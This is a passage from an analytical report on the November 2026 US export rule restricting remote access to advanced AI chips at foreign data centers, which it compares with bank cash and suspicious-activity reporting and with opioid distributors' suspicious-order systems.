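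A foreign data center can also need a licence for chips it already has. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the machines stay in the same building with the same operator. If the Norwegian data center had bought its chips in 2025 for European customers, it would need a licence before renting 800 of them to a Chinese company in March 2027. A change in a customer's ownership could presumably cause the same problem. If a Chinese group bought a Danish start-up that was renting 800 chips, the operator would be serving a restricted company without having signed a new contract.

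The duty applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including a data center operator that had no part in importing it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that foreign data centers run by American companies are not exempt. Under Note 2 to the section, server makers also lose the usual allowance for foreign goods with a small share of American parts if they have reason to know, at any point in the chain of production and use, that the finished machine will serve a prohibited purpose.

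The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 800 H100s in Malaysia would not need one under this rule to rent them in Texas. The abandoned cloud proposal had roughly the opposite coverage, since it applied to American providers but not to their foreign subsidiaries.

### Twelve million TPP in chips

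Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's peak speed, weighted by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length

An H100's TPP in 8-bit arithmetic is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. In 16-bit arithmetic the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same. A supplier therefore doesn't need to know which number format the customer will use, although the format could double the estimates of training compute in the first section. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group.

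BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware, but the National Law Review article made estimates for common products.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

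The new threshold, equivalent to 758 H100s, is low by the standards of the earlier rules. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The two limits aren't fully comparable, because the earlier one counted chips shipped and the new one counts access to chips, but WilmerHale expects the new threshold to affect more companies.

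BIS wants to find people training frontier models and also to stop restricted companies from running advanced models. It names weapons development and cyber-espionage among the possible uses. The low threshold would be hard to justify by the first aim alone, but a few hundred chips can handle a large workload with a finished model. The threshold is still a rough proxy, because it doesn't depend on whether a customer has any connection with an army or an intelligence service.

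The main test is practical because a data center can work out aggregate TPP from its contracts and a datasheet. It does not need to measure utilisation, tell one training run from several, or ask what the customer rents from an unrelated provider. The test therefore entirely removes three of the five unknowns in the first section, along with most questions about purpose. The remaining unknown is the identity of the customer's own customers, which the rule makes much more important.

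The threshold measures speed, so calculating it doesn't require choosing a time period. This avoids the gap in SB 1047, where an operator had to decide how many months of rental to add up, but it means that customers who get the same amount of computing can fall on different sides of the threshold. A restricted company that rents 750 H100s around the clock has access to 11.9 million TPP, just below the threshold. If it rented 1,500 for twelve hours a day, it would get the same number of operations but have access to 23.7 million TPP, well above the threshold.

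On-demand rental is harder to count. A customer's account may allow it to start up to 1,000 chips when it normally uses 50, and "access" could refer to either number. A cautious operator would remove the ambiguity by lowering the account's limit, with little inconvenience to the customer.

### Two customers with 400 chips each

Suppose a data center in Thailand rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each company has access to about 6.3 million TPP, roughly half the threshold, and together they have about 12.7 million.

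Whether the data center is above the threshold depends on whether it must add together the chips used by different restricted companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly resolve this. The wording suggests that it must, because it refers to access provided to "companies" in the plural and concerns the total access the data center provides. But a lawyer could argue that the rule's purpose is to limit what any one restricted company can do, and that two unrelated firms with 400 chips each cannot do the work of one firm with 800.

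Counting customers together rather than separately would make a large difference to operators with many small customers. Thirty Chinese start-ups with 26 H100s each would have access to 12.3 million TPP in total, so a data center that had to add them together would need a licence, even though nobody would normally think of this business as a supercomputer for China. The data center would also have to keep a running total, because the thirtieth customer's order would change the legal position of the other twenty-nine.

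If operators may treat each customer separately, a Chinese company could easily split its rental by setting up two subsidiaries that each rent 400 chips. The operator could catch this by adding together the chips rented by customers with the same ultimate parent, which it has to identify anyway. It would have much more trouble detecting two companies with different owners that were secretly working on the same model.

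Spreading chips across several sites owned by one operator will usually not keep them under the threshold. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The links can be digital as well as physical. Most large cloud companies let customers move work between sites, so they may have to count all the chips in a region or more. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer recommends that companies write down the method they use.

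Renting from unrelated operators is a simpler way around the threshold. A restricted company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten data centers, or 7,000 chips in all, without exceeding 11.1 million TPP at any of them. Slow connections between the data centers would make one large training run difficult, but the company could serve a finished model from all ten without much trouble. An operator could not detect this from its own records, and the main test does not require it to try.

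### When the data center cannot answer

Under the 2024 cloud proposal, a provider could gain by not asking what its customers were doing. Note 3 to section 744.24 discourages chip sellers from doing the same. BIS expects a supplier to obtain information about the data center's KYC checks and be able to produce it on request. The information must include whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers.

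If the data center does not provide enough information, whether it is unwilling or unable to, the supplier has a red flag. This "presumptively" gives the supplier knowledge of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the red flag before going ahead with the sale.

Suppose a server supplier has orders from ten foreign data centers, each with 5,000 H100s. Seven provide records showing that they are well below the threshold. Two cannot because their resellers keep customer lists private, though none of the final users is restricted. The tenth refuses because it rents 2,000 chips to a Chinese company. For these three, the supplier must get more information, apply for licences or give up the sales. The rule stops the shipment that worries BIS but also delays two harmless ones. Without the presumption, the supplier might have shipped to all ten and argued afterwards that it knew nothing.

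I̶t is reasonable to put the uncertainty on the supplier here, because it can withhold something the data center wants.

Data center operators that have always kept their customer lists confidential must now decide whether doing so is worth risking their next delivery of chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to the information they need, so some will have to renegotiate with customers who have done nothing wrong.

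A supplier may sometimes be able to resolve the red flag by calculation. If a data center has 5,000 H100s and can show that no restricted company has access to 4,300 of them, the other 700 provide only 11.1 million TPP. The data center would be below the threshold even if every unidentified customer were Chinese, provided it had no linked sites. BIS asks for information "sufficient to verify compliance", and this calculation ought to qualify, though nobody has tested it yet. If BIS accepts it, small data centers would avoid much of the work.

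The answers to the ownership question are harder to use. The licence requirement depends on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, but the checks must also cover indirect ownership and control. A Singaporean company with a Singaporean parent and a 30% Chinese shareholder does not obviously trigger the licence requirement, yet the shareholder might control it through board seats. BIS wanted to catch companies that restructure or spin off a business to avoid the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the note as expanding the idea of an ultimate parent to include control, which would leave the supplier to judge such cases.

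False answers are a bigger weakness. Supplying tidy records based on customers' lies does not in itself raise a red flag about a data center. The supplier sees the data center's checks, the data center sees the customer's documents, and a determined customer can arrange for those documents to name a respectable owner. Because the presumption applies to missing answers, it gives a dishonest customer a reason to invent plausible ones.

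Note 3 also fits the data center's own dealings less well, because it describes a supplier asking a foreign data center for information. When an operator rents out chips it already has and a reseller refuses to name the final user, the operator may face only the ordinary knowledge test, which gives it an incentive not to ask. An operator that expects to buy more chips will eventually need the user's name, but one that has all the chips it wants has less reason to press the reseller.

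The supplier must warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs permission, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But after delivery the supplier has already been paid, and until the data center places another order, learning about a new Chinese customer could only cause the supplier trouble.

### Uses that still matter

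In most cases, whether a provider needs a licence depends on capacity and headquarters. Take the earlier example of ten customers with 60,000 H100s each, and suppose the machines are in Malaysia and three of the customers are Chinese. The data center needs a licence to serve those three, even if they use the chips only for weather forecasting. Section 744.24 does not require a licence to serve the other seven, even if all of them train frontier models, unless they do so for a restricted company.

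End use matters again in an exclusion for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS considers this use less dangerous than others. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates new content does not qualify. The exporter must also report the arrangement to BIS.

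A data center would have trouble checking this from its own readings. Recommenders also have to be trained, so a classifier that correctly detected training would not show whether the customer was building a recommender or a language model. Because the definition includes the word "exclusively", a Chinese video company that used 1,000 H100s for recommendations all year and then trained a chatbot on them for one weekend would no longer meet it. The exporter that filed the report would probably have relied on an attestation and might never learn about the chatbot training.

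The exclusion still gives the government some information, because a customer that wants to use it must let someone tell the government that the customer has a large block of chips and what it claims to do with them. BIS can compare that claim with the customer's public products. By 27 November, BIS's home page, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, linked to instructions for the reports, with a warning that they might change. It did not appear to include answers to common questions about the rule.

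Purpose matters again when an unrestricted customer works for a restricted one. In its introduction to the rule, BIS explained that a customer works "for" a restricted company if it trains models for that company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. A Korean company that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model under contract for a Chinese bank clearly qualifies. The data center invoices a Korean company with a Korean parent, and even perfect identity checks would not reveal the contract with the bank.

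"Providing" a model is much less clear. Suppose a British start-up uses 1,000 H100s to serve its own language model to 5,000 business subscribers, ten of which are Chinese. It might be providing a model to restricted companies, but those ten may account for a tiny share of its computing. If the data center counts all 1,000 chips, the total is 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold. If it counts only the capacity that serves the ten, the total is far below it. The second approach makes more sense because the threshold is meant to measure how much compute restricted companies receive, but it requires the start-up to break down its usage by subscriber and share the figures with the data center.

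Data centers will probably handle this by contract. They can require customers to promise not to train or provide models for restricted companies above some limit, and to get the same promise from their own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects both sets of contracts to be amended this way. Honest customers will then come forward when their business changes, but if a customer signs dishonestly, the promise will mainly help the data center show that it lacked knowledge.

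### Monthly reports on five countries

BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted to prohibited users. The requirement applies whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports.

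Each report is due on the first business day of the following month. It must give:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product's name, stock number and export classification;
- its TPP, the quantity and the date.

A supplier should have nearly all of this in its sales records, whereas the cloud proposal would have required a provider to describe a customer's training run. Meeting the deadline may be harder, since a supplier that ships on Wednesday 31 March 2027 has to report the shipment the next day. "Additional end users" could also cause some difficulty if BIS takes it to include everyone who rents the chips, because a cloud company's customers change constantly.

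The reports will show the government which American-owned companies received chips in these countries, and how many, but not who is using the chips a month later. If an American cloud company received 5,000 H100s in Malaysia under the exclusion and then rented 800 to a Chinese company, the supplier's report would be complete and correct, and the cloud company would still need a licence under section 744.24.

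The rule does not require data centers to send BIS a regular list of their large customers. The government will learn about those customers from licence applications, recommender reports and any records it asks suppliers to produce. BIS may therefore never learn of a data center that wrongly concludes it is below the threshold, unless someone examines its supplier's files.

### Existing contracts and past conduct

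A data center that was already providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies before the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline because BIS is slow.

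The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, although WilmerHale thinks BIS means the 12 million threshold. If so, an operator that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company could avoid the deadline by taking back 50 of them before February. The penalty is also unclear. BIS warns that operators without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which might mean only that they cannot buy more chips. WilmerHale could not find the specific prohibition that these licences would lift. An operator that continues an old contract has arguably made no new transfer, so the general rule on changes of use may not apply.

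BIS also said that the 2023 control on chips "for" a restricted company has always covered a data center where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than 50% of total compute. Companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", according to the passage Holland & Knight quotes. The older control and the new threshold cover different data centers.

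| H100s in the data center | Rented to one Chinese company | Above 12 million TPP? | Above 50% of compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 350 | No (5.5 million) | Yes (58%) |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | Yes (19.0 million) | Yes (60%) |
| 10,000 | 500 | No (7.9 million) | No (5%) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes (15.8 million) | No (10%) |

(The percentages assume that every chip is equally busy. If "total compute" means actual use, the operator needs the utilisation data that the main threshold let it ignore.)

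Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review article objects that BIS has made its ban retroactive. They have a good case, because BIS had said publicly that renting out capacity was not an export, and the 2023 text did not mention remote users. As recently as May 2026, BIS issued guidance on chips for companies with Chinese headquarters. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), BIS told genuine data center operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using their existing chips on the basis of that guidance. An operator could reasonably have taken this as permission to continue.

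BIS has a partial answer, because a company that built a data center solely to serve one Chinese customer could have guessed that the chips were "for" that customer. Officials had also warned industry about data centers that train models for companies headquartered in China, according to King & Spalding's *Navigating Enforcement Risks Facing Data Centers*. This supports BIS in the extreme cases, but it does little to show that anyone knew where the 50% line was.

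Nvidia has set a similar limit for its partners. Citing CNBC, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that the company requires them to provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients. They must also join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official status. Meeting the 51% condition satisfies BIS's test for past conduct but gives little protection under the new test. A partner with 10,000 H100s could meet Nvidia's condition while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, which would provide 77.6 million TPP, more than six times the threshold.

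The tracking condition could matter more, because a chip maker normally does not know where its chips are after the first sale. If the system shows Nvidia where the chips are and how heavily partners use them, Nvidia will know more than most suppliers, but it would still have to ask the partners who their customers are. The extra information could also expose Nvidia to a charge that it knew about a prohibited use, so it has taken on some legal risk in return for control over its partners.

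### Whether BIS had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale argues that the rule appears to stretch this power to cover a service that foreign companies provide using machines already abroad. BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of its controls on chip sales. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around those controls by using data centers in third countries.

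The part of the rule that applies to suppliers looks easier to defend. Sending a chip from the United States to Malaysia is plainly an export, and BIS has long restricted shipments because of how the buyer will use the goods. The argument is weaker for a Malaysian operator that bought its chips lawfully and later signs up a Chinese customer. BIS has to call this a transfer, although the chips have not moved and the customer never possesses them.

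BIS weakened its own case by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale reads that support as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data center company Introl. Tom's Hardware reported around the time of the rule's release that the bill had been stuck in the Senate for more than ten months. It has not become law, and supporters would have to reintroduce it after this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

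The announcement also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of disagreement within the government. Most of the early commentary comes from law firms whose clients have to comply, so it understandably emphasizes burdens and legal doubts. But a foreign operator can't safely wait for a court to resolve those doubts, because it may need chips from an American supplier in the meantime, and Note 3 already requires that supplier to ask who its customers are.

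## Bank reports of cash and suspicious transactions

Compute rules borrow the KYC check from banks, which have long had a similar problem. A bank knows who its customer is and how much money moves, but seldom what the money is for. US law deals with this through two separate duties. A bank must report large cash transactions whatever their purpose, and it must report transactions that look criminal, whether or not they involve cash.

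Both duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its later amendments, which also apply to casinos, money transmitters and other financial businesses. The reports go to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which lets law enforcement agencies search them.

### Two duties, two triggers

A bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. If a car wash deposits $12,000 in cash, the bank normally reports it, even if the car wash deposits that amount every week. The bank only has to count the money and identify the people involved.

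Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) requires judgement. A bank must file one when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction involves the proceeds of crime or is meant to evade the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, if it has examined the available facts and found no reasonable explanation.

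The thresholds in the table were current in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. The report counts come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which covers the year ending in September 2025.

| | Currency transaction report | Suspicious activity report |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Amount of cash | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect |
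| Threshold | Above $10,000 in a day | $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the offence and whether the bank can identify a suspect; no minimum for crimes by the bank's own insiders |
| Deadline | 15 days | 30 days after the bank detects the facts, or 60 if it has no suspect |
| Reports in fiscal 2025 | 21.5 million | 4.8 million |

Banks must also build a risk profile of each customer and monitor accounts for suspicious transactions. Without these duties, the "reason to suspect" standard would mean little, because a bank could choose not to look. Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal had a similar knowledge test but no duty to monitor.

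That proposal also did not distinguish between the two kinds of trigger. Its training report would have worked like a CTR on the capacity reading and like a SAR on the awareness reading. Banks avoid this ambiguity because each trigger has its own form. Filing a CTR on the car wash does not imply wrongdoing, and a bank that finds the deposit suspicious files a SAR as well.

### Splitting, exemptions and secrecy

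If banks looked at each deposit separately, a customer could avoid a CTR by depositing $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon. Since 1987 banks have had to treat cash transactions as one if they know that the transactions are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. They must combine transactions from all their branches and cash machines, but they total deposits and withdrawals separately.

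Banks disagree about how much they need to know to comply with this rule, even though it has a fixed unit and a fixed period, which SB 1047 lacked. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 13 banks and credit unions. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) describes one large bank that records who is handing over the cash from $500 upwards, in case later deposits take the total above $10,000. Three other large banks don't collect this information below $10,000.

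Depositing $9,000 a day for a week, or $9,000 at each of four banks, is a federal crime called structuring if the customer does it to avoid a report, even if the money was earned honestly. The offence covers deposits spread across several banks, even if no single bank can see the whole pattern. A bank that suspects structuring must file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

SARs recorded more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Many law enforcement officials told GAO that criminals who try to avoid CTRs make themselves easier to catch in other ways. But bank staff said some customers split a transaction because they are uncomfortable giving personal details. The bank has to report these customers too, and splitting the transaction may be a crime even if they have done nothing else illegal.

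Banks can exempt other banks and government bodies from CTRs without filing anything, but to exempt a listed company or an ordinary business they must file a form and review the customer's status every year. A shop that also transfers money or sells lottery tickets qualifies only if those activities bring in no more than half its revenue, so the bank has to find out what share they make up.

Federal law protects a bank from being sued over a suspicion it reports in good faith, even if the suspicion is wrong. Under the 2024 draft rule, a cloud company would have had much less protection, because a report that the rule did not require could have violated the Stored Communications Act.

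A bank must not tell the customer that it has filed a SAR, since a guilty customer could move the money or destroy evidence. This secrecy makes it awkward to ask the customer for an explanation. NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries* lists a September 2026 joint statement by FinCEN and the banking supervisors on keeping SARs confidential when communicating with customers.

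### How much law enforcement uses the reports

Financial businesses filed about 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal by the end of that period. Even for reports filed in 2014, which had been available the longest, the share was only 7.6%. Many agencies also search copies on their own systems. Through the portal and their own systems combined, agencies opened fewer than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023.

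These percentages measure use only roughly, because an investigator can read a summary in the portal without opening the report, or download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. No comparable figure for SARs appears to be public. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) quotes GAO findings that FinCEN receives only limited data on how law enforcement uses the reports.

Investigators mostly use CTRs as an archive, searching for a suspect's name and opening whatever matches, so a low percentage does not by itself mean the reports are useless. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96% of agencies with direct access had used CTRs in the previous three years. But an estimated 90% could have used SARs instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

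SARs lead to new investigations much more often than CTRs do. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of new investigations by the criminal division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, began with a report filed under the Act. FinCEN attributes 89.3% of these to SARs and 9.2% to CTRs. Since businesses filed more than four times as many CTRs as SARs, a SAR was roughly forty times as likely to start a case. CTRs may have been more useful once a case had begun, since the main suspect in about two-thirds of the new investigations had one on file.

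*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026), a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues from those two numbers that the Act does not work. The comparison understates the reports' value because it leaves out the help they give to investigations that began in another way. FinCEN's figures overstate it, because they count 5,957 FBI arrests in fiscal 2025 of people "tied to" reports, whether or not the reports helped to catch them.

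The cost to banks is also uncertain. GAO calculated from FinCEN's estimates that a CTR costs about $3.40 to file. Some banks agreed, but others put it at $10 to $81 because several employees check each report. If investigators open about one in thirteen reports, as they did with the 2014 reports, banks spend about $45 per opened report at the lowest estimate and more than $1,000 at the highest.

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) examined 11 banks and found that verifying customers' identities took 29% of their compliance costs on average, while reporting took 28%. Total compliance costs were about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and less than 1% at the three largest. A compute rule that required only identity checks could therefore still substantially burden small providers.

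### A threshold from 1972

Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. By 2023 the equivalent sum was about $72,880, and GAO estimates that a threshold indexed to inflation would have cut currency transaction reports by at least 90% each year since 2014. Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have removed 65% of the reports filed in fiscal 2023.

The IRS (2026) defends the present threshold. Nearly half of the investigations it began in fiscal 2025 had a main suspect with a CTR under $20,000, and the median amounts in the reports it used were between $12,000 and $12,543. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most CTRs are for less than $20,000, and a suspect with a small CTR may also have a large one. GAO found that agencies opened about 3.4% of reports above $50,000 in 2023 but only 2.2% of those below. Still, a higher threshold would let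 criminals handle larger sums without a CTR, and an estimated 76% of agencies thought it would harm their work.

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that his department was working on higher thresholds, possibly with allowances for banks that have known a customer for a long time. Treasury does not appear to have proposed a figure since.

FinCEN has lowered the threshold in some places. From 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027, certain money services businesses near the Mexican border must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses Along the Southwest*. This lets the government collect more information where it expects drug money without changing the national rule.

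### Why banks report too much

A bank decides whether to file a SAR without knowing whether its customer is guilty. If it considers only its own costs, it will file when

chance of a crime × expected penalty for not reporting it > cost of filing.

Suppose a report costs $200 in staff time, and failing to report a real crime carries a 1% chance of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is then $10,000, so the bank saves money by filing whenever it thinks the chance of a crime is above 2%. Of 50 transactions at that threshold, 49 would be innocent.

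When a bank reports innocent customers, they lose privacy and investigators spend time on the reports, but the bank bears neither burden. Good-faith protection and secrecy strengthen the incentive to report too much, because those customers cannot successfully sue and will probably never learn about the report. The government can also punish banks severely for failing to report. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all on TD Bank, but it does not normally fine banks for needless reports.

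It is hard to measure how much over-reporting this causes. SAR filings rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, but the cause could be more fraud rather than more caution. CTRs provide clearer evidence because the law lets banks stop filing them on some customers. Representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely used these exemptions because setting one up took more time and money than filing and carried a greater risk of breaking the rules.

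Many reports are therefore about ordinary businesses. Food retailers, restaurants and petrol stations were the three most common industries in CTRs, but investigators opened only 1.5% to 1.8% of the reports on them in 2023, compared with 2.3% of all CTRs. Even IRS investigators, who want to keep the $10,000 threshold, support exempting more low-risk businesses of this kind.

GAO had already warned in *Money Laundering* (1994) that the volume of CTRs made analysis difficult, expensive and slow. Congress ordered new exemptions that year, and Treasury introduced them in 1997 and 1998. But the number of CTRs rose by about 62% between fiscal 2002 and 2023, which suggests that the exemptions were too narrow or too troublesome to use. After its 2024 review, GAO again recommended reducing the number of unused reports. FinCEN agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

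In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a change that could reduce defensive reporting. Once a bank had set up a proper compliance programme, the government would generally reserve major action for "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. FinCEN also accepted in the proposal that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. In the example, if the expected penalty fell from $10,000 to $2,000, the bank would file only when it thought the chance of a crime was above 10%. A needless report would still cost it only the $200.

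### How well the comparison with compute holds

The currency transaction report (CTR) is a good model for reporting contracted capacity but a poor one for reporting training, because a bank can count cash exactly, while a cloud company can only estimate how many operations a customer runs. The total processing performance (TPP) measure used in the November 2026 chip rule is closer to cash because it can be determined more exactly.

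Large compute contracts are also much rarer than large cash deposits. If providers had to report every customer with 60,000 H100s, the government might receive a few dozen reports a year and could read all of them. The low rate at which investigators open CTRs therefore doesn't predict how many reports they would read under a compute rule with a high threshold. That rate is more relevant if the threshold is low, or if legislators leave the threshold unchanged while chips get faster and cheaper, as Treasury did with the $10,000 threshold for cash.

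Suspicious activity is harder to identify when a provider has few customers, though. A bank can compare one restaurant's deposits with those of a thousand others. A cloud company may have five customers with 60,000 chips, each doing something different, so it has little basis for deciding which is behaving oddly.

Banks also learn from known crimes. FinCEN published twelve alerts, notices and analyses in fiscal 2025, on subjects such as cash smuggling by cartels and the use of deepfakes to fool banks. Cloud companies have no comparable record of secret training runs. Training a large model is also normally legal, unlike drug dealing, so a provider that correctly recognised a training run would not have reason to suspect wrongdoing from that alone.

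A duty like the SAR would work better for detecting false names, stolen cards and hidden owners, where cloud companies can use many of the same warning signs as banks. But banks' checks can also miss hidden owners. Banks must identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer, and one person who controls it. The National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* explains that banks must verify these people's identities but may normally take the customer's word that they own or control the company. Changes that FinCEN proposed on 17 November 2026 would keep this allowance. A compute rule with the same allowance would catch careless customers more easily than determined ones.

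Banking law has also made it easier for financial institutions to share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 have registered to do so, although only about 1.4% of SARs in fiscal 2025 mentioned such an exchange. Cloud companies have no equivalent arrangement. Egan and Heim recommended that the government publish guidance on how these companies could share information without breaking antitrust law.

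FinCEN can also ask banks to search their records for people whom investigators reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism. In fiscal 2025 it sent 1,065 such requests, covering 6,883 people and organisations, and received 64,259 positive responses. Like the record-keeping in SB 1047, this avoids sending the government millions of reports on innocent customers, but FinCEN has to know whom to ask about. A similar system for compute could find the contracts of a developer already under suspicion, but it would miss developers the government had never heard of.

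## Opioid distributors and reports of suspicious orders

US drug distributors also have to report suspicious customers, but they have less information than banks do. A distributor buys medicines from manufacturers and ships them in bulk to pharmacies. It knows how many opioid painkillers each pharmacy has ordered from it, but it doesn't normally see the prescriptions or meet the patients.

### A duty without a number

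The Controlled Substances Act lets opioids pass only between manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors that have registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). This is meant to prevent diversion, the transfer of legal drugs to illegal uses. Judge Keenan, writing for a federal appeals court in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation* (2025), explained that registered companies also have to police themselves because the DEA cannot watch each one closely.

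Each distributor must design and operate a system that detects suspicious orders, and must report them to the DEA. The regulation that requires this dates from 1971, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *DEA’s manufacturer and distributor data-collection requirements are changing*. Under the regulation, suspicious orders include those that are unusual in size or frequency and those that deviate substantially from a normal pattern.

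The DEA sets no number of pills above which an order counts as suspicious. Its *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* says that distributors may decide whether to set thresholds for their customers, and at what level, without the agency's involvement. A single national number would work badly, because an order for 20,000 pills might be ordinary for a pharmacy beside a hospital but very strange for one in a village. Without a number, though, distributors are unsure what the DEA expects. The FDA Law Blog, which is written by industry lawyers, complains that the agency has explained its views mainly in conference talks, settlements and decisions on individual companies.

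### Limits based on past orders

Distributors dealt with this by giving each pharmacy a monthly limit and holding any order that went over it. The first three companies in the table supply about 90% of the US opioid market. In *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, Judge Pillard (2017) described in detail the system of another distributor, Masters Pharmaceutical.

| Distributor | Monthly limit for a pharmacy |
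|---|---|
| AmerisourceBergen | Three times its average over the previous four months |
| Cardinal Health | Four times the average for pharmacies of its size |
| McKesson | Its average past purchases times a multiplier |
| Masters | Its highest monthly total in the previous six months |

These formulas set very different thresholds. Suppose a pharmacy orders 10,000 pills in an average month and has never ordered more than 12,000. Masters would have held an order that took the pharmacy's 30-day total past 12,000, while AmerisourceBergen would have waited until the total reached 30,000.

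Masters' limit would have caught many innocent orders. If a pharmacy's monthly totals vary at random around a steady level, the latest month will be higher than each of the previous six about one time in seven. The pharmacy would therefore go over its limit almost twice a year for each drug.

AmerisourceBergen's formula has the opposite problem, because it lets a customer's orders grow very quickly. If the company recalculated the limit every month, the same pharmacy could order just under 30,000 pills one month, then 45,000, 71,000 and 117,000, without reaching its limit. Cardinal's comparison with similar pharmacies is harder to evade this way, though it would flag a small pharmacy that served a cancer clinic.

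A former DEA investigator proposed six other formulas at the Huntington trial, but the judge found none of them convincing.

When an order reached the limit, the three large distributors held it for an employee to review. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders over its limit from one pharmacy in Cabell County, West Virginia, and reported 16 of them to the DEA. Cardinal reported only a few orders a year, and McKesson reported almost none in 2008 and 2009. Employees reviewing orders honestly could clear many of them, so a low reporting rate does not prove that a distributor broke the law.

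Keenan found that distributors often raised a pharmacy's limit when the pharmacy was close to exceeding it. An AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that they were near their limits so that they could ask for an increase and avoid "a bunch of orders" going to the DEA. The company also adjusted one pharmacy's limit because opioids were the pharmacy's main business, and less than a year later the DEA blocked that pharmacy from buying them. Some McKesson employees described its increases as "almost automatic", though the company had changed its procedures by 2013 and granted fewer increases afterward.

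None of this explicitly violated a DEA regulation. The distributors chose their own thresholds, so they could raise them to file fewer reports.

### What it takes to clear a held order

Masters lost its licence to sell controlled drugs because of how it handled orders that its software had held. The company had paid $500,000 in 2009 to settle charges that it failed to report suspicious orders from internet pharmacies, and had promised to build a better system. Its new software held unusual orders, and staff had a written protocol for investigating them. In 2013 the DEA accused Masters of ignoring the protocol when it sold oxycodone, a powerful opioid, to eight pharmacies in Florida and Nevada.

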